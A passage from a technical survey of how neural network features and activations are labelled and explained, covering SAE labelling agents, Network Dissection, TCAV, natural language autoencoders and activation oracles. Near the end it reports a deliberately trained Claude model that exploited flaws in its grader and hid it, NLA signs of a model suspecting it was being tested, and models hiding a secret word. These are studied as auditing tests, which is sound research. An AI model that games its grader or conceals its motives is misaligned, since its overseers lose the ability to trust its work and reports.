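Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that features with no clean meaning limit how high scores can go. The low human scores add little to that case and are better evidence that labels score well when a model can apply them easily, whether or not they are complete. The agent's behaviour fits this explanation. On one feature it tested four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording its label and gained two percentage points. It seldom used steering, because describing a feature's effects in the label didn't raise the score.

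*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the scores that guide the agent. Its agent writes one label for what activates a feature, another for what the feature promotes, and a third for how the two are related. For example, if a feature were active on "cat" and "kitten" and promoted "cute" and "lovely", the third label would describe a step from cats to affectionate language. The agent scores each label separately and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds.

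The score for the input label combines the share A of matching texts that activate the feature with the share B of closely related but non-matching texts that don't:

S = 2AB / (A + B)

A label that is too narrow lowers B, because the feature also fires on texts outside it, and one that is too broad lowers A. If every matching text activates the feature but so do half of the near misses, S is 0.67. Near misses are much harder to reject than random texts. The output score rises when a label covers words the feature promotes and falls when it covers words the feature suppresses, so "affectionate words" scores well unless the feature also suppresses many of them.

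On 100 features, the agent's input score was 91.4%, against 78.3% for an earlier agent. Its output score was 66.7%, against 27.8% for labels based on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' amplification method. The output comparison favours the agent, because it revised its labels using the same kind of score and used over 150 times as many tokens. Still, Liu and colleagues show that an agent will investigate a feature's effects if its score depends on them. Among features with reliable input and output labels, the two labels differed in meaning for 70.7%. That is higher than the 59% in the hand comparison of 100 features, although the criteria were different.

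A language model also judged whether the third label made sense. Two researchers rated 40 of these labels without seeing the model's scores, and they agreed with it on 95.0% and 92.5% of them. A different language model agreed with it on only 80.4% of a larger set.

### Auditing labels and choosing what to read

When models both write and grade labels, a mistake that they share can go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues built a system that brings people back in without asking them to read everything. For each of 16,384 features, three language models write labels and three automated tests score them. Researchers look at the features where these sources disagree or where a judgement would be most informative, and sort each into one of five categories:

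- the labels fit;
- the labels miss a pattern in the wording, such as a shared suffix;
- the labels miss a pattern in the context, such as topic or tone;
- the feature responds to unrelated things;
- the feature and a neighbour divide one concept arbitrarily.

The categories need different fixes. A better prompt might fix a label that misses a suffix, but relabelling can't fix a feature that responds to unrelated things. A classifier trained on the researchers' decisions categorises the features that nobody has read, which assumes that features with similar scores and levels of agreement have similar problems. Agreement between labellers is also weaker evidence when they all saw the same texts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn of shared biases.

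Auditing randomly chosen labels is simpler, and it helps researchers decide whether to trust the labels in general, but not which ones to replace. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's check of the first 50 features, 19 labels failed, so the failure rate for the whole SAE is probably between 26% and 52% if those 50 features are typical.

People also have to decide which features to check. Bouchacourt and Brison start from one search result and look at the four features that most separate two competing passages. For a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, these four features account for about three-quarters of each passage's match with the question. One of them is labelled "pandemic impact", yet it is active on this question, which has nothing to do with a pandemic. The feature may encode impact more generally, and someone who checks its label in this context can notice the problem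 without reading the labels of the other 3,068 features.

In another example, the question is which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids, and how often. The search engine ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. The features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the wrong passage, and only "infant health" favoured the right one. All four labels could predict activations equally well, so their scores wouldn't show that the patient's age was what mattered, and somebody who knows what the search is for has to judge that.

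## People's own groupings and fixed lists of concepts

In most of the studies so far, researchers picked an axis and looked for one label that fit its examples. This works badly for polysemantic units, which no single label fits. Before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were common, some researchers had people or programs sort examples into groups, so that each group could have its own name. Others started from a list of named concepts and searched the network for a unit or direction that matched each one. Researchers still use such lists to test SAE features.

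### Sorting bird pictures before naming them

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier of bird species. They trained a small extra network to compress the 4,096 numbers in one of the classifier's last layers into five features per species, with almost no change in accuracy. A species' score is a weighted sum of its five features. For each photograph, the researchers kept the fewest features that supplied at least 90% of the positive part of this sum, and made a heatmap for each feature showing where in the photograph it came from. This gave 1,502 heatmaps for 691 photographs of 12 species.

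Five annotators saw all the heatmaps for a species together, without knowing which feature each came from. They grouped similar heatmaps and named each group, and they could leave any heatmap out. For most species, they left roughly 20% to 40% unnamed. Most photographs had at least one named heatmap, but for most annotators, fewer than half of the photographs had every heatmap named. Some unnamed heatmaps highlighted the background or the edge of the picture, and others made sense but had too few similar ones to form a group. The annotators largely agreed on which heatmaps to leave out. The most common outcome was that all five named a heatmap, and the next most common was that none did.

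Annotators' groups are harder to compare, because each annotator decided how finely to divide the heatmaps. Suppose one annotator sorts 20 heatmaps into "wing" (12) and "eye" (8), and another splits the same 12 into "open wing" (7) and "folded wing" (5) and calls the other 8 "head". If each group can be matched with only one other, the best option is to match "wing" with "open wing" and "eye" with "head", which covers 15 of the 20 heatmaps, an agreement of 0.75. If "wing" can be matched with both kinds of wing, the agreement is 1. In the actual data, agreement averaged 0.78 with single matches and 0.91 with multiple matches. Allowing multiple matches is lenient, since an annotator who put everything into one group would agree perfectly with everybody.

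People often gave matching groups different names. Among groups with single partners, the names meant the same thing for 57% of the shared heatmaps, as with "beak" and "nose". This rises to 98% if one name only has to cover part of the other, as with "wing" and "wing and eye". By the stricter measure, the share ranged from 30% for the green-tailed towhee to 98% for the red-winged blackbird. So people can see the same distinctions and still choose different words, which may also have lowered the agreement between volunteers who described image features in free text.

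The groups often did not match the network's features. About two-thirds of the heatmaps in a group came from the same feature, but only about half of a feature's heatmaps ended up in the same group. A single label per feature would have missed many of the distinctions between groups. Some of these distinctions are small, such as between "wing" and "open wing", so the features may be less polysemantic than the figure suggests.

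### Turning groups into new axes

A year before the study of mid-range images, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, used a program to do the grouping. They took the 100 images that most activated a neuron in an image classifier and clustered them by the distance between their activations across the whole layer. They then removed outliers and clusters of fewer than five images. Each remaining cluster gave a new axis,

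v = m / ‖m‖

where m is the average activation of the cluster's images. Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports and a few net-like patterns, and the method replaced it with one axis for apples and one for sports. Only 52 of the 100 images were left at that point, so the two new labels don't account for nearly half of the neuron's top examples.

The number of axes also depends on a distance threshold that the user sets. For a neuron that responds to underwater scenes, a lower threshold separated scuba divers from scenes such as coral, and a higher one merged them.

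Eight people tried to find an image from a different cluster among images from one axis, and they were always right. This is encouraging, but the task is easy when the images differ as much as a sports picture and apples. The participants also accepted a suggested label 97% of the time, but accepting a label is easier than independently choosing the same one. O'Mahony and colleagues also report that a cluster's images score much higher on the new axis than on the neuron. The method guarantees that their average score is at least as high, because the average on an axis v of length 1 is m · v, where m is the mean of the images' activation vectors, and m · v is largest when v points along m.

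Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, clustered inputs by their activations across a whole layer. This can find groups of inputs that are not among any single neuron's most extreme examples.

### Building a detector for a concept somebody noticed

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces ConceptExtract, a tool that lets the user decide what counts as a group. It displays image patches on a map, placing those with similar activations close together. The user names a concept, picks a few patches that show it and a few that don't, and trains a small detector on the model's activations. They then correct the detector's confident mistakes and train it again. One round takes about 50 seconds.

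In one example, the model had to find lost cargo on roads. A user noticed that it sometimes missed objects in the shadow of a tree and trained a detector for "shadow". The model did worse on the images this detector found. The researchers then trained the model further on images with artificial shadows, and the overlap between predicted and actual cargo rose from 50.6% to 53.1%. This is consistent with shadows causing the misses but doesn't confirm it, because the overlap was measured on images with and without shadows, and the extra training alone may have helped.

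Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) now do much of this work. Ideally, apples and sports each get their own feature, and nobody has to start from neuron 35 or set a distance threshold. But the size of the dictionary affects how finely the SAE divides concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that an SAE can split one concept over several features or merge concepts that often occur together. When a concept is split, people may have to group several features under one name.

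### Matching units to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from images in which people had already labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. They labelled most of these pixel by pixel. For each unit k, the researchers found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. The positions above the threshold form the unit's active region in an image, Mₖ(x). They compared this region with the pixels labelled with concept c, L_c(x), using the intersection over union:

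IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums run over the images. If a unit's active region covers 5,000 pixels, lamps cover 8,000, and the two overlap on 3,000, the IoU is 3,000 / (5,000 + 8,000 − 3,000) = 0.30. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

This is a low bar, because a unit can pass when less than 8% of its active region shows the concept, if the region and the concept cover equal areas. The formula also rules out very common and very rare concepts. Since the active region covers about 0.5% of the data, a unit can't pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5%, even if the whole active region lies inside the concept (0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04). It also can't pass for a concept that covers less than 0.02%. These limits are approximate, because the researchers left out images with no labels of the relevant kind.

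People checked the labels for AlexNet's units by looking at 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and judging whether a label described most of them. The table covers only units for which they had accepted a human-written label.

| Layer | Units with an accepted human label | Human label accepted by a second group | Network Dissection's label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
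| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where the list had too few colours and textures to describe most units. Sometimes the person and the program described a pattern differently. For one unit, the person wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk".

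When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the last of these layers with 256 random directions at right angles to each other, the number of different concepts with a match fell by 80%. In BERT, annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. The tests differ as well as the models. An annotator can accept anything that ten sentences have in common, whereas in Bau and colleagues' test a direction has to match a concept that somebody labelled in advance.

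### Concept activation vectors

A network may spread a concept over many units, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looked for directions rather than single units. They collected examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for these examples from those for random images. The classifier's direction, v, is the concept activation vector. It is a linear probe like those described at the start, and its name comes from the examples.

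The researchers then tested whether moving along v changes the model's output. If f(x) is an image's activation and h is the model's score for a class such as "zebra", the sensitivity is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9, however small the increases are.

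Any set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random images. They kept a concept only if its average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. This removed a misleading link between "dotted" and zebras in one layer. But with 500 repetitions even a small difference can be significant, so the test can show that an effect is consistent without showing that it is important. For example, if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.009, and an average of 0.53 would pass the test.

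They also used extreme examples to check axes that already had names. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The vector probably encoded the suits in the photographs of CEOs used to train it, so the name "CEO" described those photographs better than what the vector encoded.

To test TCAV scores, researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. Some networks saw many wrong captions and others saw none. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the image, and the TCAV scores matched this closely. Fifty people tried to judge from heatmaps whether the image or the caption mattered more to a network. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. They were very confident roughly as often when they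 were wrong as when they were right.

Zhao and colleagues used the same score in ConceptExtract. For one classifier, the score linked "human face" to the prediction of a tench, a type of fish, probably because many training photographs show people holding one.

### Changing the images changes the labels

The choice of probe dataset, which mattered in the BERT study of text, also matters when labels come from a fixed list. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Network Dissection to 123 neurons of a scene classifier, using two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. About half of the neurons (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix) got very different labels from the two collections, not counting minor differences such as "plant" and "potted plant". Neuron 47, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "airplane"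 with Pascal.

The researchers considered whether these neurons were polysemantic, responding to both concepts. Only seven of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both, so they concluded that this was not the reason. The size limits in the formula weaken this argument, because a neuron that responds to both pool tables and planes can't score above 0.04 for "airplane" in a collection with too few planes.

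Concept activation vectors also changed between the two collections. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined data, a concept's two vectors had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although each detected the concept well in its own collection. The two vectors may still detect the same thing, because nearly perpendicular vectors can rank images similarly if they differ mainly along directions in which the images vary little. Scoring each collection with the other's vectors would test this more directly.

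Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. They also found that many concepts on the list were harder to detect than the scenes they were supposed to explain. One method's explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and three other concepts, all harder for a linear classifier to detect than "bathroom". The model may therefore recognise a bathroom without first recognising the objects in it.

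### How many concepts people can handle

A program can search through 1,197 concepts, but people may struggle to use an explanation that combines many of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people, 100 of whom marked which concepts from a list were present in an image. The researchers then used explanations of four possible scenes, based on the same concepts, to calculate which scene best fitted each person's marks. The other 25 people saw only example images for each scene and guessed the model's prediction directly.

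| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Seconds per image | Correct scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 | 63.6% |
| Example images | (not applicable) | 11.6 | 60.0% |

People missed more concepts as the list grew, and longer lists didn't help them identify the scene. The 4.8-point advantage of eight concepts over example images could easily be chance. Each of those two groups had 25 people and individual results varied widely, so the difference has a standard error of nearly eight points.

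The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts, partly because 82% of people said they preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and the largest drop in accuracy came between 8 and 16. The results support keeping lists short but don't show that 32 is a natural limit.

### Checking SAE features with edited images

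In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues combined a fixed list of concepts with a test of whether a feature responds to the concept it matches. They trained SAEs on activations from CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes and everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. They treated each feature as on or off for an image and looked for the features that best matched each annotation.

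Because an SAE may split a concept across features, the method can match up to three features to one annotation. It picks the best feature, sets aside the images it covers, and looks for another to cover the rest. Suppose ten of 100 birds have spotted breasts. One feature is on for six of them and for no other birds, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Another is on for the remaining four and one plain bird. If a bird counts as detected when either feature is on, all ten spotted birds are detected with one false alarm, and F1 rises to 0.95. In the study, sets of features consistently matched the annotations better than single features did.

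Counting a detection when either feature is on works if each feature covers some of the cases. It doesn't work for the example Klotz and colleagues use to motivate the method, in which a striped belly is split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Detecting a striped belly would require both features to be on.

A match can also come from something that merely occurs with the concept. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of birds, in which a breast might change from plain to spotted, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes with one kind of object removed. Their score is

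TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in the on-or-off state of the features matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of pairs, the "plain" features switch off in 30%, and nothing changes in the opposite direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on the edited pairs. They did better at matching annotations, especially with larger dictionaries, which contain more accidental matches. Even after the researchers subtracted the untrained SAEs' scores, matching improved up to 2,048 features for one common type of SAE trained on CLIP's activations for birds, while the score on edited pairs peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. A label can therefore fit the annotations better while the feature responds less to what the label describes.

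The top four images for one feature matched to "sports ball" were all about tennis, but one of them contained no visible ball. Removing the ball from a tennis photograph would test whether the feature responds to the ball or to the rest of the scene.

The edited pairs also contain errors. Features matched to attributes that were supposed to stay the same still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday scenes. Some of these changes may come from the generator, as with the mug shots. In a blind check, people rejected about one in ten of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

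### Names that are not on the list

A label from a fixed list is easy to test, because the annotations show where the concept is present or absent. But the method can't find concepts the list leaves out. The list for everyday photographs contains objects such as balls but not activities such as tennis, so the best available label for a tennis feature may be "sports ball". Klotz and colleagues suggest that some features with no match encode backgrounds or simple visual properties that nobody annotated.

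Open naming can find these missing concepts. The lost-cargo images had labels for roads and obstacles but not for shadows, and a person noticed the shadows by looking at the model's mistakes. Open naming also lets people read too much into examples, as the BERT annotators did when they found patterns in random sentences.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by letting people propose a name and then annotating new examples for it, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did for grooming. They needed 343 people to test that one label, so testing every feature in an SAE this way would be hard.

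## Translating activations straight into text

Most of the labels described so far came from a person or a language model that looked at examples and worked out what they share. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that doesn't use examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained a language model to describe a single activation in text. The method, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), has led researchers to a real fault in a model's training data, but it also produces a great many false statements.

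### A round trip through words

An NLA consists of two language models, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets of text about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Researchers grade the rebuilt activation against the original, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes and so they can't grade the text directly.

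If h is an activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than if it always returned the mean. Suppose there are only four activations, with two coordinates each:

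| Activation | Rebuilt from the description | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| (0, −1) | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.08 |

The errors average 0.24. Each of the four activations is at a squared distance of 1 from their mean, (0, 0), so the FVE is 1 − 0.24 / 1 = 0.76.

Training begins with text summaries, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation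 accurately, while the reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose. The summaries, and a penalty for drifting too far from their style, keep the descriptions in ordinary English.

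### From Russian replies to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on a conversation that had ended in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

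They then counted how often each language was mentioned in the descriptions of five conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model began to write in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Because mentions of the reply's language were so persistent and often began before any plausible cue in the prompt, they suspected that some foreign prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their answers were left untranslated. This would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

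Reading top examples would have been a slow way to make this discovery, because somebody would first have had to pick out the relevant features from thousands. But the discovery doesn't confirm everything in the descriptions. An activation that encoded only "the reply will be in Russian" could have produced the same mentions of Russian, even if the model had formed no view about the user. That hardly mattered here, because the descriptions only had to suggest where to look.

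### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

An NLA also lets researchers steer a model by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

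The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a steering direction:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

At a strength α of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

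Since the edited text contained "mouse", the direction may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for an odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that increased the number of odd answers more than a random direction did. The researchers concluded that the NLA had captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading. The direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows a causal link between the activation and the answer, but does not establish whether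 the activation holds a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

### Right theme, wrong details

One description of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, uses this phrase to warn readers about invented details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text to measure how common such inventions are. They had a smaller model split each description into claims and check them. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

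The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it may also repeat a mistake. Agreement among these descriptions is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the NLA, the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one example, from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look a little like the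 real one, so the activation may have carried some information about its spelling that the verbaliser filled out into a name.

These percentages probably overstate the amount of invention. The judge had only the text up to the chosen token, so a correct statement about what the model predicted would come next could count as unsupported. The descriptions also contain a lot of correct information. A language model given only the descriptions answered questions about the source texts with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

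### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description only has to let the reconstructor identify the activation. Suppose a description has two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without changing the score.

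When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness to the topic alone would produce this order. The differences were also noisy. All of the claims concerned the text, so the test gives no information on claims about the model, such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

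Flipping claims to false alternatives gives a more severe result than deleting them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, flipped 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA, one at a time, and found that reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general gist. The 2% is a lower bound, because a similar test, checked separately, detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the flip test misses dependence equally often, the share would be only about 7% or 8%.

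Dingeto also trained toy NLAs on synthetic texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the two models developed private codes, false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor, given the same descriptions, relied on this wording much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for such codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. Reconstruction suffered little, so they did not find private codes in the large models.

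Independent tests of the starting phase show most clearly that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. Lek and colleagues note that NLAs that start from different summaries can reconstruct equally well while differing in how plausible their descriptions are. In these tests, one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B started from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for an NLA with normal summaries, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The normal NLA's rate was 7.6%, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Both figures are far below those for Opus 4.6, so a small model may exaggerate the problem. More reassuringly, when every starting summary ended with the same irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage, reinforcement learning soon removed it.

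The evidence is mixed on whether training generally makes descriptions less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation and bad writing increased as the FVE rose. An index combining the two problems correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Almost any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

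### A reward that ignores useful information

Lek and colleagues identify another weakness in the reward, which the four activations in the table above can illustrate. Suppose a description reveals only that the activation is horizontal, so it must be (1, 0) or (−1, 0). This rules out half of the possibilities. But if the reconstructor must return a single vector of length 1, the lowest average loss it can achieve is

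2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of the activations that remain possible. The mean of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is zero, so the loss is 2, the same as with no description at all. A description that leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) also rules out half of the possibilities, but it lowers the loss to 0.59, because those two activations lie closer together. The reward therefore favours descriptions that narrow things down to a neighbourhood and can ignore others that are equally informative.

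Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the activation is horizontal is enough to identify it as "right". The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

| Model | Released NLA | NLA retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
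|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | (none) | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions. It is a clear improvement, but most of the claims still lack support.

### Claims that nobody can check

A reader can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself, but the most interesting claims are about the model and are much harder to check. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that these signs became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic or steered the model away from the idea of being tested, and more common when they steered it towards that idea. Šekrst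 and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that a state encoding only "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way. The measurements are therefore better for comparing prompts than for establishing what Claude believes.

NLAs did help in a test with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator that had an NLA but no access to the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. It succeeded less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

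NLA descriptions didn't help explain behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Neither NLA descriptions nor labelled SAE features improved its predictions over the conversation alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Labels from top examples also name a concept without saying what behaviour it causes.

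### Asking an activation a question

Unlike a verbaliser, an activation oracle lets a researcher choose the topic by asking a question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activation. One test used versions of Gemma 2 9B that hinted at a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

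The researchers warn that oracles often guess wrongly and don't signal when they are unsure. A question can also suggest its own answer. If somebody had asked an oracle whether Opus 4.6 took the user for a Russian speaker, the question might have prompted it to guess "yes", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count the verbaliser's unprompted mentions of Russian as stronger evidence. They also found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by ten percentage points.

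### One activation or one axis

Top examples show what many inputs at one end of an axis have in common. A verbaliser instead describes a single activation, which combines everything the model encodes at one point in one text. The description doesn't show which direction is responsible for which part, so an NLA can't directly name a principal component or an SAE feature.

Labels based on top examples and descriptions from a verbaliser also go wrong in different ways. Top examples are real inputs from which the reader infers a label. Somebody who labelled the BERT neuron "song titles" would have been right about the questions shown and wrong only about the rest of the axis. A description generated by a verbaliser can be false even of the single text it describes. A sceptical reader can return to the top examples and try another label, but a description offers no similar evidence to reconsider.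 A verbaliser doesn't need a probe dataset, though the texts and summaries used to train it may shape its descriptions in ways that are harder to see than a probe dataset's influence.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description is about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE feature needs only one label, and calculating its strength on new text takes very little compute.

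One proposal for combining the methods is to take a feature's top texts, cut each one off at the token where the feature is strongest, and verbalise the activation there. A language model then reads the descriptions instead of the texts and writes a label for what they share. A real common theme should recur across the descriptions, unlike invented details. But the verbaliser may also add similar remarks to many descriptions, such as comments on unfinished phrases, and these could end up in the label.

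In a first trial on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, labels written from the descriptions and labels written from the top five texts both predicted new examples hardly better than chance, so the trial can't show which method is better. One feature's strongest texts were about the sales site Redbubble. The label from the texts named the site, while the label from the descriptions was about online selling in general, which also covered the next text, from a honey shop. A software release note and an article about a bandit ranked lower and fit neither label.

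A more direct approach is to have the model put the feature's direction into words. *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024) describes how to insert the direction in place of a word and ask the unmodified model what the word means. The researchers compared the answers with labels from top examples for 100 features on which the two seemed to disagree. Judged strictly, the model's answer alone was right for 20 features and the label alone for 21. Judged more generously, the counts were 33 and 9. The labels came from a weak model that had seen few examples, so the comparison favours the new method. The method also struggled with spelling. For a feature active on words that start with "Char", the model offered definitions that seem to fit "charity" and "charming".

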